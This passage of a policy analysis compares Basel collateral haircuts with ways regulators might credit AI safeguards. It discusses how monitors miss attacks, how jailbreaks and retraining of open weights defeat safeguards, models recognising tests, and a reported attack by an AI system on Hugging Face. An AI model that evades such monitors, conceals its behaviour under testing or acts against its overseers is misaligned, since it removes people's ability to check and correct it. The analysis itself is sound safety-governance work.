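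The Bank of England's later *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) supports this. It estimates that 30-year index-linked gilt yields rise by more than about 80 basis points in only 0.2% of five-day periods. At 99% confidence, again assuming a normal distribution, the figure would be about 65 basis points. Because index-linked gilts pay most of their value at maturity, a rise of that size would cut the price by roughly a sixth, while the five-day haircut is 2.8%. The estimate is based on ten years of data that include September 2022, which raises it, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

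### Why the lenders did not lose

Suppose a bank lends GBP 100 million through a repo against 30-year gilts worth GBP 103 million. After the 2.8% haircut the gilts cover the loan, so the bank needs no capital for it under the risk-weighted rules. If the borrower defaulted and the gilts fell by 24% before the bank could sell them, they would fetch GBP 78 million, and the bank would lose GBP 22 million.

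Lenders avoided such losses by calling for more collateral as prices fell. Bank Underground's *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023) estimates that LDI investors faced about GBP 66 billion of margin calls between the government's announcement and the Bank's intervention on 28 September, around 80% of it on repos. Funds sold gilts to meet the calls, which pushed prices down further. Bank Underground attributes a price fall of around 7% to this forced selling, based on a comparison of gilts that LDI funds held heavily with similar gilts that they did not. That effect alone is larger than the ten-day haircut. A haircut based on past prices can easily miss this effect, because its size depends on how many borrowers have pledged the same bonds.

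Margin calls might not have been enough for much longer. On 26 September, fund managers' reports implied extra sales of at least GBP 50 billion of long gilts, in a market that traded about GBP 12 billion a day. According to Cunliffe's letter, many funds were close to having negative net assets by the next evening, after which their lenders would probably have had to sell the gilts themselves. The Bank of England then offered to buy long gilts, and 30-year yields fell by more than 100 basis points in a day. Because of the public rescue, as with AIG in 2008, the loss record is weak evidence of how well the protection would have worked on its own.

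### Changes to the discounts after 2008

The Basel Committee made its main fixes in December 2010, in the first Basel III text. It doubled the haircuts on securitisations, which until then had been the same as those on company bonds. The ten-day haircut on a top-rated securitisation with more than five years left to maturity rose from 8% to 16%.

The ban on resecuritisations as collateral dates from the same text. The 2019 version of CRE22 from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision applies the ban in both the banking and the trading book, and under every calculation method then available, including banks' own models. The 2008 haircuts on CDOs, many of which consisted of other securitisations, seem to justify the ban. Dealers on average lent less than half the value of CDOs rated AA to AAA, and then stopped lending against them.

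The 20-day holding period for large or illiquid netting sets (groups of trades under one netting agreement) also dates from 2010. For repos, this is four times the usual period and doubles the haircut. The haircut on a long-dated, top-rated securitisation rises from 11.3% to 22.6%, above the average of 17.1% that dealers applied to top-rated mortgage-backed securities in 2008. One illiquid trade lengthens the period for the whole netting set, so a bank has good reason to keep such trades under a separate agreement.

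A netting set counts as large if it has more than 5,000 trades, which is a crude measure of how hard it would be to close out. A set of 5,001 simple trades gets the longer period, even though a slightly smaller set of complicated ones may not. But anyone can check the number of trades, and a bank would find it harder to dispute than a supervisor's opinion of its portfolio.

The December 2017 Basel package raised the haircuts on long-dated corporate bonds but left those on long-dated government bonds at 4%, five years before the gilt crisis.

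### Doubling the holding period after disputes

Another of the 2010 changes corrects a bank's holding period using the bank's own experience of collateral disputes. When prices move, the two sides of a trade may disagree about how much collateral one owes the other. The bank's capital calculation assumes that margin arrives on time, but the bank goes without the disputed collateral until the dispute is settled.

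Under the current text from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank must double the minimum holding period for a netting set for the next two quarters if the set had more than two long disputes in the previous two quarters. A dispute counts as long if it lasted longer than the bank's estimate of the margin period of risk, which is the time between the last exchange of collateral and the close-out of the trades after a default.

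In the earlier repo of EUR 100 million of seven-year AAA government bonds against cash, the bank might estimate a margin period of five days. If it has three disputes with the counterparty between January and June, lasting seven, eight and 12 days, its holding period doubles from five days to ten for July to December. The haircut rises from 2.83% to 4%, and the exposure from EUR 2.83 million to EUR 4 million. The haircut grows with the square root of the holding period, so doubling the period raises it by only 41%. If the netting set already had a 20-day period, the disputes would extend it to 40 days and raise the haircut from 5.66% to 8%.

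Nobody has to judge who was right in order to apply the rule, and the penalty ends if the disputes stop. The penalty also applies only to the netting set in which the disputes arose, so a bank isn't penalised on its other business because of one difficult counterparty.

The rule's main weakness is that it counts disputes without regard to their size. Three long disputes over EUR 10,000 each trigger the doubling, but two over EUR 10 million each do not. A bank with two disputes on record might also concede the next one to avoid the doubling, and so hold less collateral than it believes it is owed.

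### The leverage ratio

All these repairs depend on someone identifying the weakness in a discount. The leverage ratio, which the Committee also introduced in the 2010 package, limits the damage from weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Collateral and guarantees don't reduce a loan's exposure in this ratio, and a bank may not net its loans against deposits, with limited exceptions to these rules, including for some cash margin on derivatives and some repos with the same counterparty.

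When AA company bonds worth EUR 80 million secure the EUR 100 million loan in the running example, its risk-weighted assets are EUR 24.5 million. The risk-based rules then require EUR 1.47 million of Tier 1 capital, while the leverage ratio requires 3% of the full loan, or EUR 3 million. But the leverage ratio applies to the whole bank, not to each loan. Since the risk-based minimum is 6% of risk-weighted assets, the leverage ratio is stricter only when a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. A bank with many risky unsecured loans could therefore overstate the value of its collateral without the leverage ratio becoming the stricter minimum.

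Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), a commentary opposing recent cuts in American capital requirements, describes risk-based rules as more precise than the leverage ratio but more open to arbitrage. In April 2026 the leverage requirement for the eight largest American banks fell from 5% to an average of 3.9%. Regulators had justified the cut by saying the risk-based rules would remain the binding constraint. The March 2026 proposals would loosen those rules too, and together with a lower surcharge for the largest banks they would reduce required common equity by nearly $88 billion. The commentary's objection to this sequence is fair, because a backstop is most useful when the main rule is becoming less strict.

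But raising the ratio has a drawback. If the ratio is a bank's binding limit, the bank gets no capital relief from asking for collateral and needs as much capital for a safe government repo as for an unsecured loan.

### Supervisors, disclosure and minimum haircuts

Under Pillar 2, supervisors can address problems that the leverage ratio doesn't capture, such as too much collateral from one issuer, but they have to find those problems first. Money and Banking reports that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory capacity by more than 30% over the past year, which weakens this backstop in the United States.

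Disclosure lets investors look for problems as well. Under DIS40, banks publish how much of their lending is backed by collateral, guarantees or credit derivatives, and their exposures before and after mitigation. An investor can see whether a bank relies heavily on collateral, but not whether a court would uphold the pledges.

The 2017 package added minimum haircuts for some securities financing, which apply to the terms of the loan itself. If a bank lends cash to a hedge fund or another financial firm without bank-like supervision, and takes less collateral than the minimum haircut requires, it must treat the loan as unsecured. The minimum is 6% for shares in a main index. A bank that lent EUR 95 million against EUR 100 million of such shares would fall short of it. At a 100% risk weight, its capital requirement would be EUR 7.6 million, compared with about EUR 0.7 million if the collateral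 counted.

The minimums have not been widely adopted. The European Union and the United Kingdom left them out of their versions of the final Basel III rules, and the American agencies included them only in the 2023 draft that they later rescinded. The minimums also exempt loans against government bonds, so they would not have restrained the LDI funds.

The Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2025) asked whether to fill that gap with minimum haircuts on gilt repos that do not pass through a clearing house. ISDA replied that minimum haircuts could raise funding costs and harm liquidity, and asked the Bank to consider the existing capital and liquidity rules first. According to City AM's *Bank of England gilt shake-up would ‘concentrate risks’ in market meltdown*, most respondents opposed the idea, and traders warned that the haircuts would reduce demand for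 British government debt. The Bank said in a feedback statement, dated 1 April 2026 by the hedge-fund trade body AIMA, that it still considers further action necessary.

### Gaming and procyclicality

Banks and borrowers can game fixed haircuts because each haircut covers assets with different risks. Six-year and 30-year gilts get the same haircut, so a borrower with both can pledge the riskier 30-year gilts without raising the lender's capital requirement. The lender may prefer this if the borrower pays slightly more for the loan. Regulators can respond with narrower categories, as the Committee did for company bonds in 2017, but banks can exploit each new boundary too.

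Replacing fixed figures with banks' own calculations doesn't remove the problem. The American proposals would lower capital requirements for some market risks with too little price data to model reliably, whereas the Basel standard raises them. Money and Banking argues that the American version would encourage banks to move into assets whose risks are hard to measure.

The opposite complaint is that market-sensitive haircuts are procyclical, meaning they make downturns worse. Gorton and Metrick illustrate this with a $10 trillion repo market. If the average haircut rises from zero to 20%, borrowers lose $2 trillion of funding. They sell assets to replace it, prices fall, and lenders raise haircuts again. Banks' own haircut estimates, which the Committee has since abolished, could have had a similar effect on capital requirements.

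Fixed supervisory haircuts avoid adding to this spiral, but they don't stop private lenders from raising their own. Stable market haircuts wouldn't guarantee stable funding either, since the money funds in the study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues barely raised their haircuts before they stopped lending against private securitisations. Minimum haircuts are partly meant to limit how sharply lenders raise haircuts in a crisis. If dealers had applied a 5% haircut in early 2007 instead of zero, they would have lent less in the boom, and the later increase would have been smaller.

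Some of the post-2008 fixes are procyclical. Margin disputes are likely to become more common when prices are volatile, so the doubling rule may raise capital requirements during or soon after a crisis. The Committee reduced this risk for illiquid collateral by telling banks to assess liquidity as if markets were stressed, so a bank that does this properly will already be using the 20-day period when a crisis begins.

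After the gilt crisis, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended in March 2023 that LDI funds hold a buffer large enough to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points. Bank staff reached this figure by adding 80 basis points for ordinary volatility to 170 for a five-day shock of the kind expected once in 100 years. Funds must hold the full buffer in normal times but may run it down in a crisis, so they should not have to sell gilts just to keep meeting the requirement.

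## Which eligibility tests could apply to AI safeguards

Banks can reduce their capital requirement with qualifying protection, but AI developers have no real equivalent. Their safeguards help them meet the duties that come with designation but do not remove the designation.

### How current AI rules treat safeguards

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks.

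That wording could cover a good safeguard, but the Commission interpreted it narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines. It expects the developer to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, using evidence such as benchmark results and the model's size. It does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for leaving the class, because in its view the model still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The EU's Court of Justice could still interpret the Act differently.

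Safeguards count at the next stage, when the developer has to show that it is managing the risks. In banking terms, they can satisfy the supervisor but cannot lower the risk weight. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, adding safeguards until the model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers may show compliance by other adequate means, and the extra duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk.

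California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, works in a similar way. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever safeguards those models have. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and use outside parties to check the results.

Developers' own policies also treat a model's capability separately from its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability keeps that label whatever safeguards it has, but OpenAI may release it only if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes its own assessment of the danger its models pose.

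*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares Basel's risk-weighted assets with an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do, and treats a shortage of expert testing rather like a volatility haircut. This section goes further by applying the eligibility tests in CRE22 to individual safeguards. The verdicts are original analysis, except where they name a source.

### Enforceability

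The Basel rules require a bank's credit protection to be legally enforceable. An AI safeguard such as a filter is software, so there is no contract to enforce, and a regulator can only test whether the developer has made a binding commitment to keep the filter running.

An output filter would pass an enforceability test in California if a large developer had committed to it in its SB 53 framework, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow that framework. Describing the filter only in a blog post would not be enough.

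A developer can later narrow such a promise. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The company announced its programme in November, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers considered it far more limited than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

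The comparison with banking is weaker on who can enforce the promise. A bank can sue its guarantor, whereas the people an AI model might harm usually have no agreement with the developer. A regulator would have to act for them, and a fine would not compensate them. For a company above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is also less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so a developer might find it cheaper to break the commitment than to keep it.

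### Irrevocability

A guarantor may not withdraw its guarantee while the bank keeps paying for it. A corresponding test for an AI safeguard would depend on who can switch it off.

Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and see only what the output filter lets through. They may trick the filter, but they cannot remove it. Refusals trained into a model with downloadable weights would fail the test, because anyone with the weights (the numbers that make up the model) can retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The same refusals might pass on a hosted model that users cannot retrain.

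The way a developer releases a model can therefore matter more than the type of safeguard. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition, *CHAPTER V*, allows for this, since thresholds "could take into account" how a model reaches the market. Some protection can survive release. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, anyone restoring that knowledge must find the material and train the model on it, which is usually harder than removing refusals.

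A hosted filter has two weaknesses. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter, so the filter's eligibility should depend on the developer's security. The Code of Practice covers security in a separate commitment. The developer can also turn the filter off. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

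Read strictly, the bank test would disqualify almost every hosted safeguard because of such rights. A regulator could instead accept a commitment to run the filter until a fixed date and give it less credit, as CRE22 does for protection that ends before the exposure it covers.

### Explicit scope

The scope of a safeguard, like that of a guarantee, must be clear. A filter would pass this test if it applied to every outside user of a named model and blocked instructions for producing a listed set of pathogens. A developer's assurance that it trains its models to be harmless would fail, because nobody could tell which harms it covers.

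A bank can say that a guarantee covers EUR 60 million of a EUR 100 million loan, but an AI developer has no comparable total for stating how much a safeguard covers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest a method that could help, in which modellers set out each step from a hazard to the eventual harm and estimate how likely and how severe each step is. A developer could use such a scenario to state which step its filter interrupts. However, they find that published scenarios tend to focus on one type of risk and usually leave out part of the chain, so few developers could meet this test well today.

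The description must also cover the whole system. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, warns that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. For example, a filter that checks the answers people read may not check the commands an agent sends to other programs. A filter for outside users also may not protect against misuse inside the company, where Mehta notes that the most capable versions often run first.

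Regulators could treat each harm separately, as banks do with parts of a loan that have different protection. A pathogen filter might reduce a developer's duties on biological risk, but should not affect its duties on cyberattacks.

### Independence from the model

Like a borrower's own bonds pledged as collateral, some AI safeguards are likely to fail just when they are needed. A test that excludes such bonds would also exclude using a second copy of a model to check the first copy's answers, because a disguised request that gets past one copy will probably get past the other. A block in ordinary software that stops an agent from reaching the internet should pass the test, because it works the same way however a request is worded.

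That result may not last. A more capable model might find a flaw in the block, and the safeguard would then be weakest when the model is most dangerous. Bankers would recognise this as wrong-way risk. The danger is real, since NPR reports that Altman made the September pledge after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. A regulator should therefore repeat the independence test for each more capable model, even if the safeguard has not changed.

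Most filters are harder to classify. Many are separate models trained by the same developer, often on similar data, so they may fail on some of the same inputs as the main model. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in ten. Together they miss one in 100 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat both. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies.

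Buying a filter from another company may not solve the problem. Mehta warns that a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, may work on similar systems at several companies before any of them has finished its own review.

### The ban on double counting

Credit for an AI safeguard would count it twice if the developer's risk estimate already reflected the safeguard. An output filter would pass this double-counting test if the developer tested the model without the filter and added it afterwards. Trained refusals would fail if the model refused many of the test questions, because those refusals would already have lowered its score.

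A regulator would therefore need to know which version of the model the developer tested. The EU avoids most of this problem by ignoring mitigations when it classifies models, but a developer contesting the presumption may submit benchmark results. If those results came from a model that declined to answer dangerous questions, its safeguards would influence the classification.

Similarly, if a developer's risk report estimates the danger that remains with all safeguards in place, a regulator should not deduct those safeguards again. It could still give credit for a safeguard that the developer added later.

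### Who could give the independent opinion

The lawyers who write legal opinions for European banks could also advise on whether an AI developer's commitment to a safeguard is binding and whether the developer may withdraw it. But they could not judge whether a filter fails on the same inputs as the model, so a regulator would also need an opinion from technical evaluators.

In late 2026 two developers brought such evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the detailed terms for those two organisations, and Mowshowitz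 quotes further terms for Apollo.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, at a level similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs |
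| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories, and decides what belongs in those categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

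All three evaluators may disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not "employee-like".

OpenAI's other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring systems. The monitoring test comes closest to an eligibility check because it examines a safeguard. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an independent opinion.

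Critics object most to the limits on contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

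Even with wider access, an evaluator may be unable to publish its reasons. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding the evidence from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator. European bank supervisors can ask for the full legal opinion, whereas Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

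Evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that many METR staff could not meet the standard required of an accountant because of their social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses those ties and says it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

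METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public despite these ties. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank also chooses and pays its lawyers, but a supervisor dissatisfied with their opinion can refuse the capital relief. No public body yet has that role for AI safeguards. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

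Lawyers also have statutes and past judgments to work from. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo test four specific claims, including that monitors would detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developers. This is a step towards checkable claims, but two competent evaluators could still use different methods and reach different conclusions.

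### Strict gates or partial credit

Developers can announce a safeguard long before anyone has tested it. Strict eligibility tests keep untested safeguards from earning credit, and they stop a developer from accumulating a large reduction from many weak ones. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of probability. They recommend the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that developers struggle to give firm guarantees about models whose workings they do not fully understand.

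All-or-nothing eligibility tests can also discourage useful measures. Trained refusals in a downloadable model will not stop a skilled attacker, but they may stop people who lack the knowledge or patience to retrain it. If these refusals receive no credit, a developer that adds them gets the same treatment as one that does not. British banks face a similar problem with loans secured on one company's shares, where more collateral does not reduce the capital they must hold.

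Mehta proposes grading the evidence instead, by weighting each hour of expert testing for the tester's independence and access. In the illustrative figures, the access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions, so 500 hours of testing with questions alone count as much as 100 hours with access to the internals. This would reward developers for opening up their models, although hours measure effort and not what the testers found. Mehta also prefers gradual measures because they are harder to game than sharp cut-offs, but would still let a dangerous test result tighten controls at once.

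Pass-or-fail tests seem best suited to facts that a regulator can check in documents: whether the developer has made a binding commitment, who can switch the safeguard off, which harm it covers and whether the risk estimate already includes it. Independence is mostly a matter of degree, so a regulator could reject a model that checks itself but only reduce the credit for a filter that shares some of the model's weaknesses. The PRA similarly chose to use supervisory review, instead of the eligibility test, to deal with the chance that a guarantor would dispute a claim.

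Regulators can also limit the consequences of a mistake by choosing what the credit reduces. If a qualifying safeguard only eased particular duties, such as by letting a developer test less often for the harm in question, the model would stay designated. A regulator that had overestimated a filter could then restore the stricter duty without first bringing the model back under supervision.

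## Setting the size of the discount for an AI safeguard

A regulator that accepts a safeguard as eligible must then decide how much it reduces the model's assessed risk. No AI law yet sets such a discount. A few proposals borrow from Basel to set one, and there is now some evidence on how reliable safeguards are.

### Proposals that borrow from Basel

The most detailed proposal is Mehta's, which covers models that developers use inside their own companies. It has three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

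Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Mehta's worked example is a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But incomplete disclosure raises the score. The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta uses the top of each factor's range, 0.85 and 0.25. That roughly doubles the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and moves the agent into the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵.

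The second measure is the weighted total of expert testing hours described earlier:

Weighted hours = Σ *h*i × *ι*i × *α*i

Here *h*i is the number of hours worked by each group of testers, *ι*i is a weight for their independence and *α*i is a weight for their access. Between the access weights of 1.0 for examining the model's internals and 0.2 for sending questions alone, Mehta gives 0.7 to testers who can retrain the model and 0.4 to those who can only send questions but have higher usage limits. For the research agent, the calculation is:

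| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent is 412 short.

The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Because of all three results, the developer must isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, give it no new users or tools, and commission an independent evaluation.

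Mehta compares these hours with a volatility haircut because there is more uncertainty about a model with little testing, but the comparison is loose. A bond's haircut depends on how far similar bonds have fallen, whereas a thousand hours of testing meet the minimum whether they uncover many failures or none. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer and leaves the test results to the third measure. The hours seem more useful for deciding how far to trust a measured result than for setting the discount by themselves.

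All the weights and thresholds are placeholders. Mehta lists four places where the Basel analogy fails. AI capability has no balance sheet that an auditor could check. No market continuously reprices a developer's risk. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. If the buffers fail, no central bank can step in, as one can for banks.

A more literal use of the Basel approach would make developers hold money in reserve. One illustrative scheme from 2026 sets the reserve at 1–3% of the revenue from a narrow model with formally verified outputs, 5–10% for an audited general model, and 20–35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify. An obvious objection is that banks hold capital because their lending creates direct financial risk, while the main worries about AI are loss of life and livelihoods. The defence is that policymakers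 already know how to use financial incentives, and that a reserve would make unsafe models less profitable. But a reserve based on revenue would miss models that a company uses only internally, since they earn none.

### What is known about reliability

Anyone can look up a bond's current price. The nearest equivalent for a safeguard is the cost of defeating it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models on this measure and found that the safeguards held on two and were defeated for under $300 each on the other two. A regulator could build a price history from such figures if someone measured them regularly, but a single round of tests on four models is not enough.

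Test results also depend heavily on how demanding the test is. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, one retired monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of harmful actions, depending on the test's difficulty. A developer that reported only the easier test would be giving an accurate but very misleading result.

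Good results may not last either. Many developers use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. A monitor that worked well on last year's model may therefore do worse on this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

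A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous content. Anthropic had earlier missed the gap. After finding it, the company raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions about safeguards in words rather than numbers. It calls catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment "likely to be mitigated" and harm from a more pervasive kind "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The limitations it lists include the possibilities that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Either would make past test results a poor guide to how a model will behave.

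In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

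This matters for a discount because a model's low risk may not be due to its safeguard. If the model is safe because it is weak, its risk would be low even without the safeguard, which therefore deserves little of the credit. A regulator that credited the safeguard anyway would carry the error over to the next, more capable model.

### From test results to a risk estimate

A regulator needs a way to turn a test score into an estimate of harm avoided. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a set level. This one concerns a hosted AI assistant that could help a novice, someone with little expertise and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

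First, paid testers try to get the protected assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Next, experts estimate how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version. The developer then adds the delay caused by the safeguards to the times estimated for the unprotected version. If the safeguards add six weeks, a novice who works for 16 weeks has only the chance of success that the unprotected assistant would have given after ten, and many people would have given up by then.

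The risk that the assistant adds is:

Added risk = *a* × *D* × (*p*1 − *p*0)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The average chance of success is *p*1 with the assistant and *p*0 without it. In an invented example, there are ten attempts a year, a successful one does 1,000 units of damage, and the chance of success without the assistant is 1%. If the assistant without safeguards raises that chance to 5%, it adds 400 units of risk a year. If the assistant with safeguards raises it only to 1.4%, it adds 40 units, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk.

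The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the true chance with safeguards were 1.8% instead of 1.4%, the remaining risk would double. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make each assumption cautious.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices need time to use the help they get. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would therefore stay below that level. The three-month and one-month figures depend on the chosen inputs, and the argument works only for slow harms. They leave harms that take only days, or only a few requests, as an open problem.

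Touzet and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases are not meant to cover every route to harm or to estimate likelihood and severity. This safety case estimates both, but only for a single route. A regulator would need a separate calculation for each serious harm, and would have little data for most of them.

### Standard haircuts

The rest of this section applies the Basel designs to one invented model. Its unmitigated risk is 100, and tests show that its safeguard removes 90. With no discount, the remaining risk would be 10. A 30% haircut changes that:

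- Credit for the safeguard: 90 × (1 − 0.30) = 63
- Remaining risk: 100 − 63 = 37

To build a table of standard haircuts, a regulator would need to know how much worse each type of safeguard performs in use than in its tests, across many models and over several years. Nobody has such a record. The monitor in the AISI study gives a single data point. Its results implied that it caught 99.8% of harmful actions at best and 77% at worst, so a haircut of about 23% would have covered the gap. But a harder test might have produced a worse result.

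A haircut on the credit also does little to distinguish excellent safeguards from good ones. If a developer improved its safeguard to remove 99 out of 100 units of risk instead of 90, the true remaining risk might fall from 10 to 1. After the haircut, it would fall only from 37 to 30.7, so the developer would get little reward for blocking nine tenths of the risk that used to get through.

The regulator could apply the discount to the failures instead. The monitor missed at least 46 times as many harmful actions in the hardest test as in the easier ones. Multiplying the example's remaining risk of 10 by 46 gives 460, which is above 100, so the safeguard would get no credit. A safeguard with a measured remaining risk of 1 would be left with 46. This method favours very effective safeguards much more, but the same evidence could give the original safeguard either 63 points of credit or none,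 depending on which formula the regulator uses.

The square-root rule for longer holding periods doesn't carry over to AI safeguards, because a safeguard may work for months and then fail completely in one day when someone finds and shares a way round it. The failure lasts until the developer fixes it, and it may affect similar models at other companies at the same time. A table that gives each safeguard its own haircut can't account for the chance that several might fail together.

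Developers with better data may ask to use their own estimates, as banks did. Mehta points to Basel's current rule that banks' internal models cannot reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. Under the same limit, a developer in the example whose own method put the remaining risk at 10 would have to report at least 26.8, which is 72.5% of the standard figure of 37. Mehta would also make developers publish both figures, so that outsiders could see any large gap between them.

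### A minimum charge for total failure

A haircut allows for a safeguard that works less well than expected, while a charge like the w factor allows for one that turns out to be worthless. With *w* at 0.15, the remaining risk in the example rises from 37 to 46.5:

100 − (1 − 0.15) × 63 = 46.5

The formula also sets a minimum of 15, however good the safeguard's test results are. A minimum suits AI safeguards better than it suited government bonds, because a safeguard's failure is often sudden and complete.

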